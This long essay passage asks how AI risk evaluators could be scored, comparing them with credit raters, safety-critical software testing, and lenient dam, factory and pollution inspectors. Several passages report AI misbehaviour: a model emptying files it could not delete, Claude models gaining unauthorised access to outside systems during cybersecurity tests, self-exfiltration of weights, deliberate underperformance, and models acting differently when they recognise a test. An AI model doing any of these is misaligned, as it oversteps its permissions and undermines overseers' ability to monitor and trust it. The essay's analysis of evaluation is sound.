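| | Credit rater | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stated annual rate | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| True annual rate | 0.56% | 0.04% |
| D | 0.00357 | 0.000255 |
| Average observations to reach a verdict | 740 borrower-years | 10,400 model-years |
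| Time needed | under 5 months with 2,000 borrowers | about 350 years with 30 models |
| Average number of failures by then | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The figure of 2,000 borrowers is realistic for a large agency. In 2024 only one of the companies S&P rated BBB defaulted, and it made up 0.05 per cent of the group, which implies roughly that many companies.

Both tests end after about four failures. When failures are rare, the number needed depends almost entirely on how lenient the rater is, and the base rate only determines how long the test takes. The credit rater's four defaults cost some lenders money, but the AI evaluator's four failures are catastrophes, so even a society willing to wait 350 years would presumably stop the test before it finished.

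One catastrophe would not settle the matter either. Each one adds 1.386 to the total, and the upper line is at 2.94, so at least three are needed to find the evaluator lenient. Three are enough only if they occur within about 4,000 model-years. Clearing the evaluator takes at least 9,800 model-years without a catastrophe. If the evaluator is accurate, the test takes 16,400 model-years on average to reach a verdict.

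The formula slightly understates the wait, because the last failure usually carries the total past the line rather than exactly to it. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) measures this excess using a marketing experiment in which 1.25 per cent of customers who received an e-mail bought something, against 0.57 per cent of the rest. Wald's test needed 2 to 14 per cent more observations than the formula gives, depending on the error rates and on whether the outcome was a purchase or a visit to the site. When failures are very rare and one failure rate is four times the other, each failure moves the total further, and an exact calculation puts the excess at about 18 per cent. That brings the wait to nearly 880 borrower-years for the credit rater and 12,300 model-years for the AI evaluator. With a sample size fixed in advance, the AI evaluator would need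 about 29,600 model-years.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The wait depends heavily on how lenient the evaluator is and how dangerous the models are. The formula gives these results for thirty models a year:

| Stated risk | True risk | Model-years | Calendar years | Catastrophes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 68,600 | 2,290 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 10,400 | 350 | 4.2 |
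| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,890 | 63 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1,040 | 35 | 4.2 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 206 | 7 | 4.1 |

Gross leniency is much easier to detect than moderate leniency, but exposing an evaluator who is wrong by a factor of ten would still take about 63 years, longer than most careers. Higher base rates also shorten the wait, but only because the catastrophes happen sooner. In the last row, which uses the rates of the lenient evaluator in the earlier ten-model example, the test takes seven years, and four catastrophes occur in that time.

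A regulator might reasonably act on weaker evidence. With error rates of 20 per cent instead of 5, the 2.65 in the formula falls to 0.83 and the minimum wait falls to about 110 years. But the evaluator may be lenient by a different factor from the one the test assumes. If the true risk is about 0.022 per cent, between the two hypotheses, the evidence from failures and clean years cancels out on average, and the wait roughly doubles to 700 years. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) shows that when the truth matches neither hypothesis, Wald's test can need more observations than a test with a fixed sample size.

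The examples so far assume that the rater is equally lenient with everyone, which makes the leniency easier to detect. If only one in ten of the agency's BBB borrowers deserves BB, the default rate for the grade rises from 0.14 to 0.182 per cent. Detecting that small a difference takes about 46,000 borrower-years, or 23 years even for a large agency. If someone knows which tenth to suspect, for instance the clients who pay the most, and tests those 200 borrowers separately, they can detect the leniency in under four years. An AI evaluator with thirty models has no subgroup large enough to test this way.

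Correlation between defaults weakens the credit result more than the table shows. The agency can collect 740 borrower-years within months, but all of them come from the same economy. In 2002, 0.99 per cent of S&P's BBB companies defaulted, well above the long-run rate for BB, so a test that assumed independence would have rejected the grade because of one bad year. But in five of the eleven years from 2011 to 2021 no BB company defaulted, and a rater who had called them all BBB would have looked perfect in those years. A fair test of a credit rater therefore needs several years, preferably including a recession, which is still far less than 350 years.

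AI models may also fail together, since many share training data, methods and safeguards, and one evaluator may apply the same flawed test to all of them. Suppose that if one model had a catastrophe, any given other model would have a one in ten chance of having one in the same year. By the standard correction for clustered samples, thirty models would then be about as informative as eight independent ones, and the wait would grow from 350 years to about 1,350. If all thirty always failed or survived together, each year would count as a single observation and the wait would be 10,400 years.

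Counting user interactions instead of model-years does not shorten the wait. If a model has a billion interactions a year, the chance of catastrophe in each is a billion times smaller, D shrinks in the same proportion, and the tester needs about ten trillion interactions. Thirty such models would still take 350 years to produce them. Counting interactions does correct one fault of the model-year, which gives a model with a thousand users the same weight as one with a hundred million. But to shorten the wait, the tester has to count something that happens more often than catastrophes, such as milder failures.

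Changing the unit also helps when testers can run cases faster than they arise in real life. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate the expected time to the first failure in testing for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They assume each input takes a tenth of a second to test. If the system receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, the expected time is 1.14 million years. If it receives one input a day, testers can run the inputs much faster than they would arrive in use, and the expected time drops to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, which removes much of the gain. AI developers can certainly put questions to a model faster than the public does, but they cannot speed up the rest of a catastrophe,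 such as the months somebody spends trying to turn the model's answers into a weapon.

### What engineers learned from safety-critical software

Engineers had much the same argument in the early 1990s over computers in aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli of NASA class a system as ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. An annual risk of 0.04 per cent is about one failure in 22 million hours, so both assumed AI rates fall in that class.

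Their main result concerns the same one-in-a-billion system, which has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers with one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure would still leave a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate. Aircraft computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. AI companies can run far more copies of a model, but they learn only how it behaves in test conditions.

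Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is only one half when t equals t₀. If thirty AI models have run for two years without a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next two years is therefore also one half, assuming the observer started with no knowledge of the failure rate and that rate stays the same.

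Few people start from ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior knowledge can justify more confidence. But they argue that for very low failure rates, prior knowledge has to supply nearly all of the confidence. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe in roughly those odds before the test begins. The test then adds little, so anyone who relies on the result is relying on the tester's prior opinion, which in AI is what the scoring was supposed to check.

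Littlewood and Strigini also consider other sources that might justify a strong prior, including the developer's record. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, and the observer began with no view of it, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no good measure of similarity for software. Successive AI models differ partly because developers are trying to give them new abilities, so the assumption looks even weaker for them.

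Repairing faults doesn't make the argument work. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers find the common faults first, which leaves many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

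The most attractive solution was to combine several imperfect safeguards. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and a voting system needs two of them to be right, then independent failures would bring the system down only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish this independence by testing. Suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in ten million hours, far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Testers could run the system for a hundred years and would probably never see a joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, failures were common enough to study, and joint failures were much more frequent than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Anyone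 who multiplies together the failure rates of an AI model's refusals, its monitoring and its containment also assumes that these safeguards fail independently.

Software may still be very reliable even when no one can show this in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. People could establish this only after many copies had been in service for a long time.

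The civil aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical targets for software errors, on the ground that no available method could verify them with enough confidence. They called for good engineering practice and documentation instead. British nuclear guidance kept numerical targets but never let a safety case assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its makers believed it to be. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety systems. The British rule is the better model for AI because it stops an evaluator from earning credit for a very low risk figure that no record could contradict.

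## Why would even an observed AI outcome often fail to score the assessment?

A bond rater can be scored on whether the bond pays, but AI outcomes are harder to use. If a model does no serious harm for a year, its developer may have altered it because of the assessment, or replaced it, in the meantime. If it does cause harm, several parties may be able to blame someone else. And many assessments are so loosely worded that no outcome could contradict them.

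### Warnings that remove their own test

Judges who decide on bail have a version of this problem. A judge who expects a defendant to skip court can keep him in jail, and then nobody learns whether he would have turned up. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, pointed out that this makes predictions hard to evaluate, because the known outcomes, or labels, exist only for the defendants whom judges released, who are not a random sample. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a prediction may change the outcome as well as hide it.

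Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best public one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model is specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. Whatever the reason, as long as the model stays unreleased, public use cannot test a judgement about what it would do in public hands.

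In other cases the developer releases the model but fixes it first. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview lacked the tool it needed to delete some files, so it emptied them instead. This behaviour seems to have occurred only in earlier versions, and the final version appears to behave better. If the final version never does serious damage, the fix may have prevented it, or the earlier versions might not have done any either.

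When a strict evaluator's warning leads to a fix or a cancelled release, it goes unrecorded whether it was correct or needless, so the evaluator gets no credit for being right. In a quiet period, a lenient evaluator will look just as accurate and much less of a nuisance.

One remedy is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. One judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and 18 fail to return. Another releases 60 out of 100, and 6 fail to return. If the two judges broadly agree about who is riskiest, the 30 extra releases account for the 12 extra failures, so about 40 per cent of the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release fail to return. The lenient judge's record shows outcomes that are missing from the strict judge's. There are too few AI models for this comparison, and developers don't assign them to evaluators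 at random.

It would be more practical to keep a copy of the model as it was when the evaluator objected. Other testers could then try to reproduce the fault. This would show whether the warning was right about the model, but not whether harm would have followed. Doctors have the same problem when a treatment decision prevents them from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) fills in the missing outcomes with experts' guesses, which it treats as imperfect. For an AI model, such guesses would amount to another safety assessment.

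Lenders have this problem because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Credit raters mostly avoid it because the issuer of a poorly rated bond still has to repay it.

### Models replaced within months

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. By the end of July, Anthropic had also assessed Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (two configurations of a single model), and Opus 5. Its next risk report, published in mid-August, described the situation as of 15 July, so it didn't cover Opus 5, which had been out for three weeks when the report appeared.

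Safeguards change just as fast. Anthropic used monitors based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it first deployed Opus 4, monitors based on Sonnet 4 for the early use of Opus 4.5, and monitors based on Opus 4.5 by the time of the February report. The newer monitors are more effective, so they may catch more misbehaviour in a later model than the older monitors caught in an earlier one, even if the later model behaves no worse.

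Anthropic's answer, in its February report, is that experience with earlier models is evidence about Opus 4.6 because the company trained them in similar ways. This is reasonable when little has changed, but it lets errors pass from one assessment to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 supports its verdict partly by comparison with Fable 5, which was about six weeks old and which Anthropic had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". Three weeks later, in its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low". In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, the company disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. So a good record with today's models may not carry over to stronger ones, even if the company keeps working the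 same way.

A better approach is to score the evaluator across many models, as investors judge a rating agency by its ratings of many borrowers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, doubt there will be time for this. They note that evaluators have no track record in forecasting future models' capabilities, and that there may be few generations of models before a dangerous one.

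Credit ratings share part of this problem. The mortgage loans of 2006 were worse than those of 2002, and people misjudged the newer securities because the older ones had performed well. But each 2006 security existed until it paid or failed to pay, even after banks had stopped making such loans. If a developer retires an AI model after eight months, nobody can observe how it would have performed in its second year.

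### Who or what caused the harm?

A default counts against a credit rating whether the cause was fraud, recession or bad management, because the rating covers all of these causes. AI assessments usually cover one cause at a time. If someone used a model to help make a weapon, the evaluator who judged the model's abilities could blame the filters, whoever judged the filters could blame the business that had switched them off, and all of them could blame the user.

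Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had internet access that the testers had not intended. It is hard to decide whether to blame the test environment for being open, the instructions for telling a model to attack something, or the model for failing to stop at a real target. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the task prompts, the models' reasoning traces, or whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. Outsiders would need those answers to divide the blame.

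In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents. Like a downgrade, this change doesn't show whether the earlier "very low" was a mistake given the evidence available then.

Whether an outcome counts against an assessment also depends on how the assessment defines the risk. Misalignment roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. Anthropic's February report included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, the August report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code from its misalignment scenario. So if a model carelessly destroyed something important in September, the harm would count against the February wording but not the August one.

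A model's safeguards can fail independently of the model itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, and that it had missed the gap for eleven months. The company then retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. An evaluator who had judged only the model's knowledge of chemistry could still have been right throughout.

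Testers can replay an AI incident, which they can't do with a credit default. They can repeat the task with the network sealed, with different instructions or with another model, and see which change stops the behaviour, although a model that recognises the replay as a test may behave differently. It would also help to agree in advance which claim each kind of failure counts against. A claim that covered harm from any cause, as a credit rating covers default from any cause, would end most of the arguments, but few evaluators would want to answer for the conduct of every user and customer.

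### What would prove "very low" wrong?

The February report judges the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It gives no probability for this. The closest it comes is a footnote on the size of harm it has in mind, which gives the example of a rise of 50 per cent or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Nobody could observe a rise in that likelihood from 2 to 3 per cent.

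Later verdicts are no easier to score. In April Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", which ranks the models by risk but doesn't give the size of the difference. On 25 June Anthropic corrected its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", because the summary did not match the main text. No event could have shown which of the two was right. By Mowshowitz's account, the August report argues that the risk is very low but rates it as low to allow for uncertainty, so the label mixes the size of the risk with the company's confidence in its estimate.

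A verdict that someone could mark needs an observable event, a period, a probability and somebody to decide the result. The February report offers suitable events, because it lists eight pathways to catastrophe and expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to pass through one of them or something similar. One pathway is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own or another model's weights to an outside computer. For that pathway, the verdict could read:

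> The probability is below 0.5 per cent that a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 running inside Anthropic will move any model's weights to a computer outside the company's control without permission. This forecast covers one year from 1 March 2026, or the period until Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.6 if that comes first. Anthropic will keep the access and network logs, and METR will publish a ruling within three months of the end date.

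The 0.5 per cent is an illustration, and Anthropic would have to supply its own figure. An escape would then count against the assessment even if no catastrophe followed, and scores could be added up across pathways and models. The February report already contains a claim of nearly the right kind, that deliberate underperformance by the model would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to run a specific experiment or build a safeguard. Researchers could check this by having people do some of the same work.

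Rewriting the claim has drawbacks. Anthropic could be right about all eight pathways and still miss a ninth, and Mowshowitz objects that the dangers a company has thought of are a poor guide to those it hasn't. The claim would also look true if nobody detected an escape, and Anthropic concedes in its February report that its automatic monitors don't cover every internal use. The same report says that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", and it is hard to see how anyone could conclude that without at least a rough upper limit on the risk, though some people would call any such number false precision.

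Private evidence makes assessments even harder to score. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessment's conclusions rely on facts it doesn't state. He doesn't mean this as an insult, since the practice lets an evaluator use commercial secrets without publishing them. But readers cannot tell whether the evaluator weighed those secrets properly.

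METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI taking over research and development, with access to some non-public material. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the published evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed partly because of evidence that came after the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

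An outside reviewer can therefore judge the argument even when no outcome shows whether the conclusion was right. Barnett and Thiergart propose building on this by requiring developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for third parties to review. One such assumption is that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task. A single counterexample in a laboratory could refute that long before any disaster.

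Rating agencies also use labels without probabilities and keep their files private. But thousands of companies have had a BBB rating, so anyone can work out what BBB has meant in practice by counting how many defaulted. Anthropic has applied "very low" to only a handful of models, which is too few to interpret the label this way.

### Catastrophes that nobody survives to score

The worst AI catastrophe would kill everyone, leaving no one to score the assessment. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that such events distort the historical record. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not to the company.) People can only look back on a past they survived, so they may underestimate how often deadly events occur.

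In one example, each period has a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. A period therefore has a probability of 0.5 of no eruption, 0.05 of an eruption that humanity survives, and 0.45 of one that ends humanity. Survivors should expect to find eruptions in 0.05/0.55 of past periods, or one in eleven, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high. This effect resembles survivorship bias, as when a researcher picks ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and credits the diet with their healthy hearts.

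Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence of survival itself. If eruptions were so common and so deadly, people would almost certainly not be here. Suppose the record shows 10 eruptions in 110 periods. If the chance of an eruption is P, the probability of that exact history is

P¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰

The last factor, the chance of surviving all ten eruptions, is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect which value fits best. The rest is the formula for a series of coin flips, which is highest when P is one in eleven. The history is more than a billion billion times as probable at that rate as at 50 per cent, so the simple count was right.

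Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and would have been alive to see humanity wiped out. She has the same evidence about eruptions as a human with the same records, so he sees no reason for their estimates to differ. The centenarians are misleading evidence only because the researcher sought out people who had reached 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would have been good evidence for the diet. S&P's default studies avoid survivorship bias in the same way, because they start from the companies rated on 1 January. A register of AI models should likewise list each model when an evaluator assesses it, and keep it listed whatever happens to it or its developer.

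The dispute isn't over. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) tested whether its estimate needed a correction for observer selection, which Thomas considers unnecessary. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay, also defends the simple count but calls its conclusion extremely uncertain. Thomas concedes that his full analysis depends on contested views about how people should reason from their own existence. Still, his central point seems right, and it implies that years without an AI catastrophe are evidence of safety, though weak evidence when there are few of them.

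His argument leaves one problem with scoring unsolved. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction next year at 0.01 per cent, and another puts it at 10 per cent. If humanity survives, the result favours the first by a ratio of only 0.9999 to 0.9, or about 1.11. Extinction would favour the second by 1,000 to 1, but nobody would be left to record it. The lower estimate will therefore score better in every record anyone can read, which gives an evaluator who cares about its reputation a reason to report it. Credit raters have never had this excuse, and AI evaluators have it only for extinction, since a catastrophe just above the FRONTIER Act's threshold would leave nearly everyone alive to score the assessment.

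## How have lenient inspectors been caught where disasters are rare?

An inspector who passes something dangerous usually gains a fee now and risks a reputation later. Let F be the fee that leniency wins, c the chance that somebody exposes it, and R the value of the reputation that exposure would destroy. Leniency pays when

F > cR

Even a very valuable reputation, R, may not be enough to keep an inspector strict where only a disaster can expose leniency and disasters are rare, because the chance of being caught, c, is then tiny. Rating agencies have long answered their critics by pointing to R, since no single fee seems worth losing a good name. That answer is fair if c is reasonably large. People who inspect dams, factories and company accounts face the same temptation, and some were lenient for years before anyone caught them.

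### When does reputation fail?

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this trade-off for a rating agency. The agency studies an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and privately gets a signal that is correct with probability e. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, and it has no reason to publish a bad one, so an honest agency with a bad signal earns nothing. If the agency calls the investment good anyway, investors catch it only if the investment is bad, which has probability e, and then defaults, which has probability p. The probability of being caught, c, is therefore ep, and inflating the rating pays when F > epR.

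Suppose the signal is correct 90 per cent of the time, bad investments default 20 per cent of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth $50 million. The chance of exposure is then 18 per cent, so lying is profitable for any fee above $9 million. If only 2 per cent of bad investments default, as might happen in a boom, that threshold falls to $900,000. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in good times, partly for this reason and partly because more investors then take ratings at face value. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of future profits also changes with the economy, since it depends on fee income, expectations and competition to hire analysts.

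The same calculation gives a much weaker deterrent for an AI evaluator. If p is 0.04 per cent a year, the illustrative risk of catastrophe used earlier for the lenient evaluator, a $50 million reputation deters lying only when the fee is below $18,000 per AI model per year. Even that overstates the deterrent, because Bolton and colleagues assume that a default lets investors tell perfectly whether the agency lied. They call this assumption somewhat extreme for credit, and it would be more extreme after an AI catastrophe, with several parties blaming one another.

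In Bolton and colleagues' model, competition between two rating agencies gives worse results than a single agency over a broad range of assumptions, because the issuer can collect both opinions and buy only the more favourable one. They favour making issuers pay before they see the rating, publishing every rating that an issuer requests, and having someone oversee the agencies' methods. Payment in advance removes the reward for inflating a rating, but it doesn't stop issuers from shopping for a good one, just as an AI developer that paid three evaluators in advance could still publish only the best of the three reports. Payment in advance may also weaken an agency's reasons to spend money on accurate methods, which is why Bolton and colleagues want oversight.

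In the model that Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) present in *Rating the raters*, reputation keeps a credit rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it inflates every time once its reputation is good enough. A good reputation can therefore be a reason for suspicion, because it makes an inflated rating worth buying. They support this with the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three big agencies rated AAA, which rose over the eight years before the paper. They propose a "platform-pays" model, in which issuers pay a central platform that picks the rater.

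On this account, a specialist firm that depends on income from assessing frontier models is less trustworthy than a large inspection company with many other lines of business. That is plausible, but two large inspection companies have signed certificates shortly before disasters.

### A dam and a factory

On 25 January 2019 a dam full of mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn babies. The dam belonged to Vale, the world's largest producer of iron ore. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection group TÜV SÜD had certified that it was stable. Vale had hired and paid the subsidiary, just as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

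According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, the subsidiary reported trouble with the drainage in March 2018, ten months before the collapse, and its recommendations were largely ignored. During an inspection, its employees also noticed that the dam fell short of the required stability factor, the ratio of the strength holding a dam in place to the load pushing against it. Instead of refusing to sign, they switched to new and faulty calculation methods, and the dam passed. As with the CDO ratings that Griffin and Tang studied, the evidence of leniency was in the rater's files before anything failed.

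The courts have been slow to deal with the collapse of the Brumadinho dam. ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), published by a Berlin legal campaign group, reports that 16 employees of the two companies went on trial in February 2026 on charges including 272 counts of homicide. Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho* that by June one of Brazil's highest courts was considering requests that could void the case. Prosecutors in Munich said in May that they expected to finish their investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nascimento (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, that the engineers who certified the dam were due to testify in Munich.

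About 1,400 claimants are also suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly €600 million, according to their lawyers in Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). After three days of hearings, the court decided to examine the company's liability in more detail and to call expert and other witnesses, the firm reported. TÜV SÜD denies liability. One of its lawyers told the court in 2021 that a dam's operator is responsible for its stability, as quoted in Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*. If the court accepts that, a certifier could be badly wrong about a dam and owe nothing to the people below it. Delay also helps the certifier, because a company that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year gives a penalty eight years away less than half the weight of an immediate one.

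The other disaster was a fire in Karachi on 11 September 2012, which killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory whose main customer was the German discount chain KiK. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA relied on an inspection by a local subcontractor. Factories pay for their own certification under this standard. Auditors working for KiK had also visited the factory several times since 2007. Investigators found barred windows and locked exits, which had trapped many of the workers.

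Most of the court rulings have concerned other parties. In 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed a claim against KiK because the claimants brought it too late under Pakistani law. In 2020 a court in Karachi found that the fire was arson linked to an extortion demand and sentenced two men to death. The same year, RINA declined to sign an agreement that came out of mediation in Italy over the certificate.

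The arson verdict does not by itself clear the certifier. A safety inspector isn't expected to predict extortion, but is expected to check that people can get out, whatever starts the fire. If the exits were already locked and the windows already barred on the day RINA issued the certificate, it was wrong about the exits, and a visitor could have discovered that without a fire. Similarly, an AI evaluator who vouched for a safeguard can't excuse the mistake by blaming the attacker who got past it.

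TÜV SÜD and RINA both had plenty of income from other work, and Mathis and colleagues expect reputation to keep a certifier honest in that situation. Perhaps it failed because the inspectors worked for a subsidiary or a subcontractor. They had a client to keep, while most of the reputation at stake belonged to a parent company or a certifier in Europe. A well-known AI verifier could have the same problem if it hands the actual testing to someone else.

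### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat caught lenient inspectors by repeating the inspectors' measurements, without waiting for a disaster to expose them.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit by an auditor the plant chooses and pays. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality.

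Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random assignment, 240 kept the old system and 233 got a new one for two years, 2009 and 2010. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
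- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later;
- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the worst.

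Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so that the researchers could see how lenient ordinary audits were.

They were very lenient. For suspended particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, and the backchecks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings also piled up just below the limit, as these shares of particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit show:

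| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Readings can pile up just under a limit without any cheating. Plants might clean up exactly as much as the law requires, or the regulator might have set the limit where most plants already were. In either case the backchecks would have piled up in the same place, and they didn't. The careless audits hid some good plants as well as many bad ones. The backchecks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it is cheaper to write down a number just below the limit than to measure a low one.

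Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had not been able to choose. That is good evidence that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors. Auditors under the new system still weren't perfectly honest, since 39 per cent of their particulate readings fell just under the limit when only 14 per cent should have.

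Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions, and average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because the regulator punishes extreme violations hardest, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

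Because each plant got the whole package or none of it, the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts, but two results offer clues. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy bonuses began. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check those as well. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work only in combination. They say that auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants can choose them, and that a plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks.

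The old system had been running for 13 years by the time of the experiment. Everyone involved already suspected that it was lenient, but they lacked a second set of measurements, which could expose the problem without a disaster.

### Inspecting company auditors

American companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Until 2002 the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, with poor results. About a month after Enron went bankrupt amid an accounting scandal, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced a clean review from Deloitte. Congress then put auditors of public companies under a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can investigate and fine them.

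Congress did not change the payment. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. In 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The United States raised c and left F roughly unchanged.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of the firm's recent audits, mostly ones that look risky and a few at random. They read the working papers and question the staff to judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, but they don't audit the company again. They judged that the auditor had too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per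 cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rates were 26 per cent and 20 per cent.

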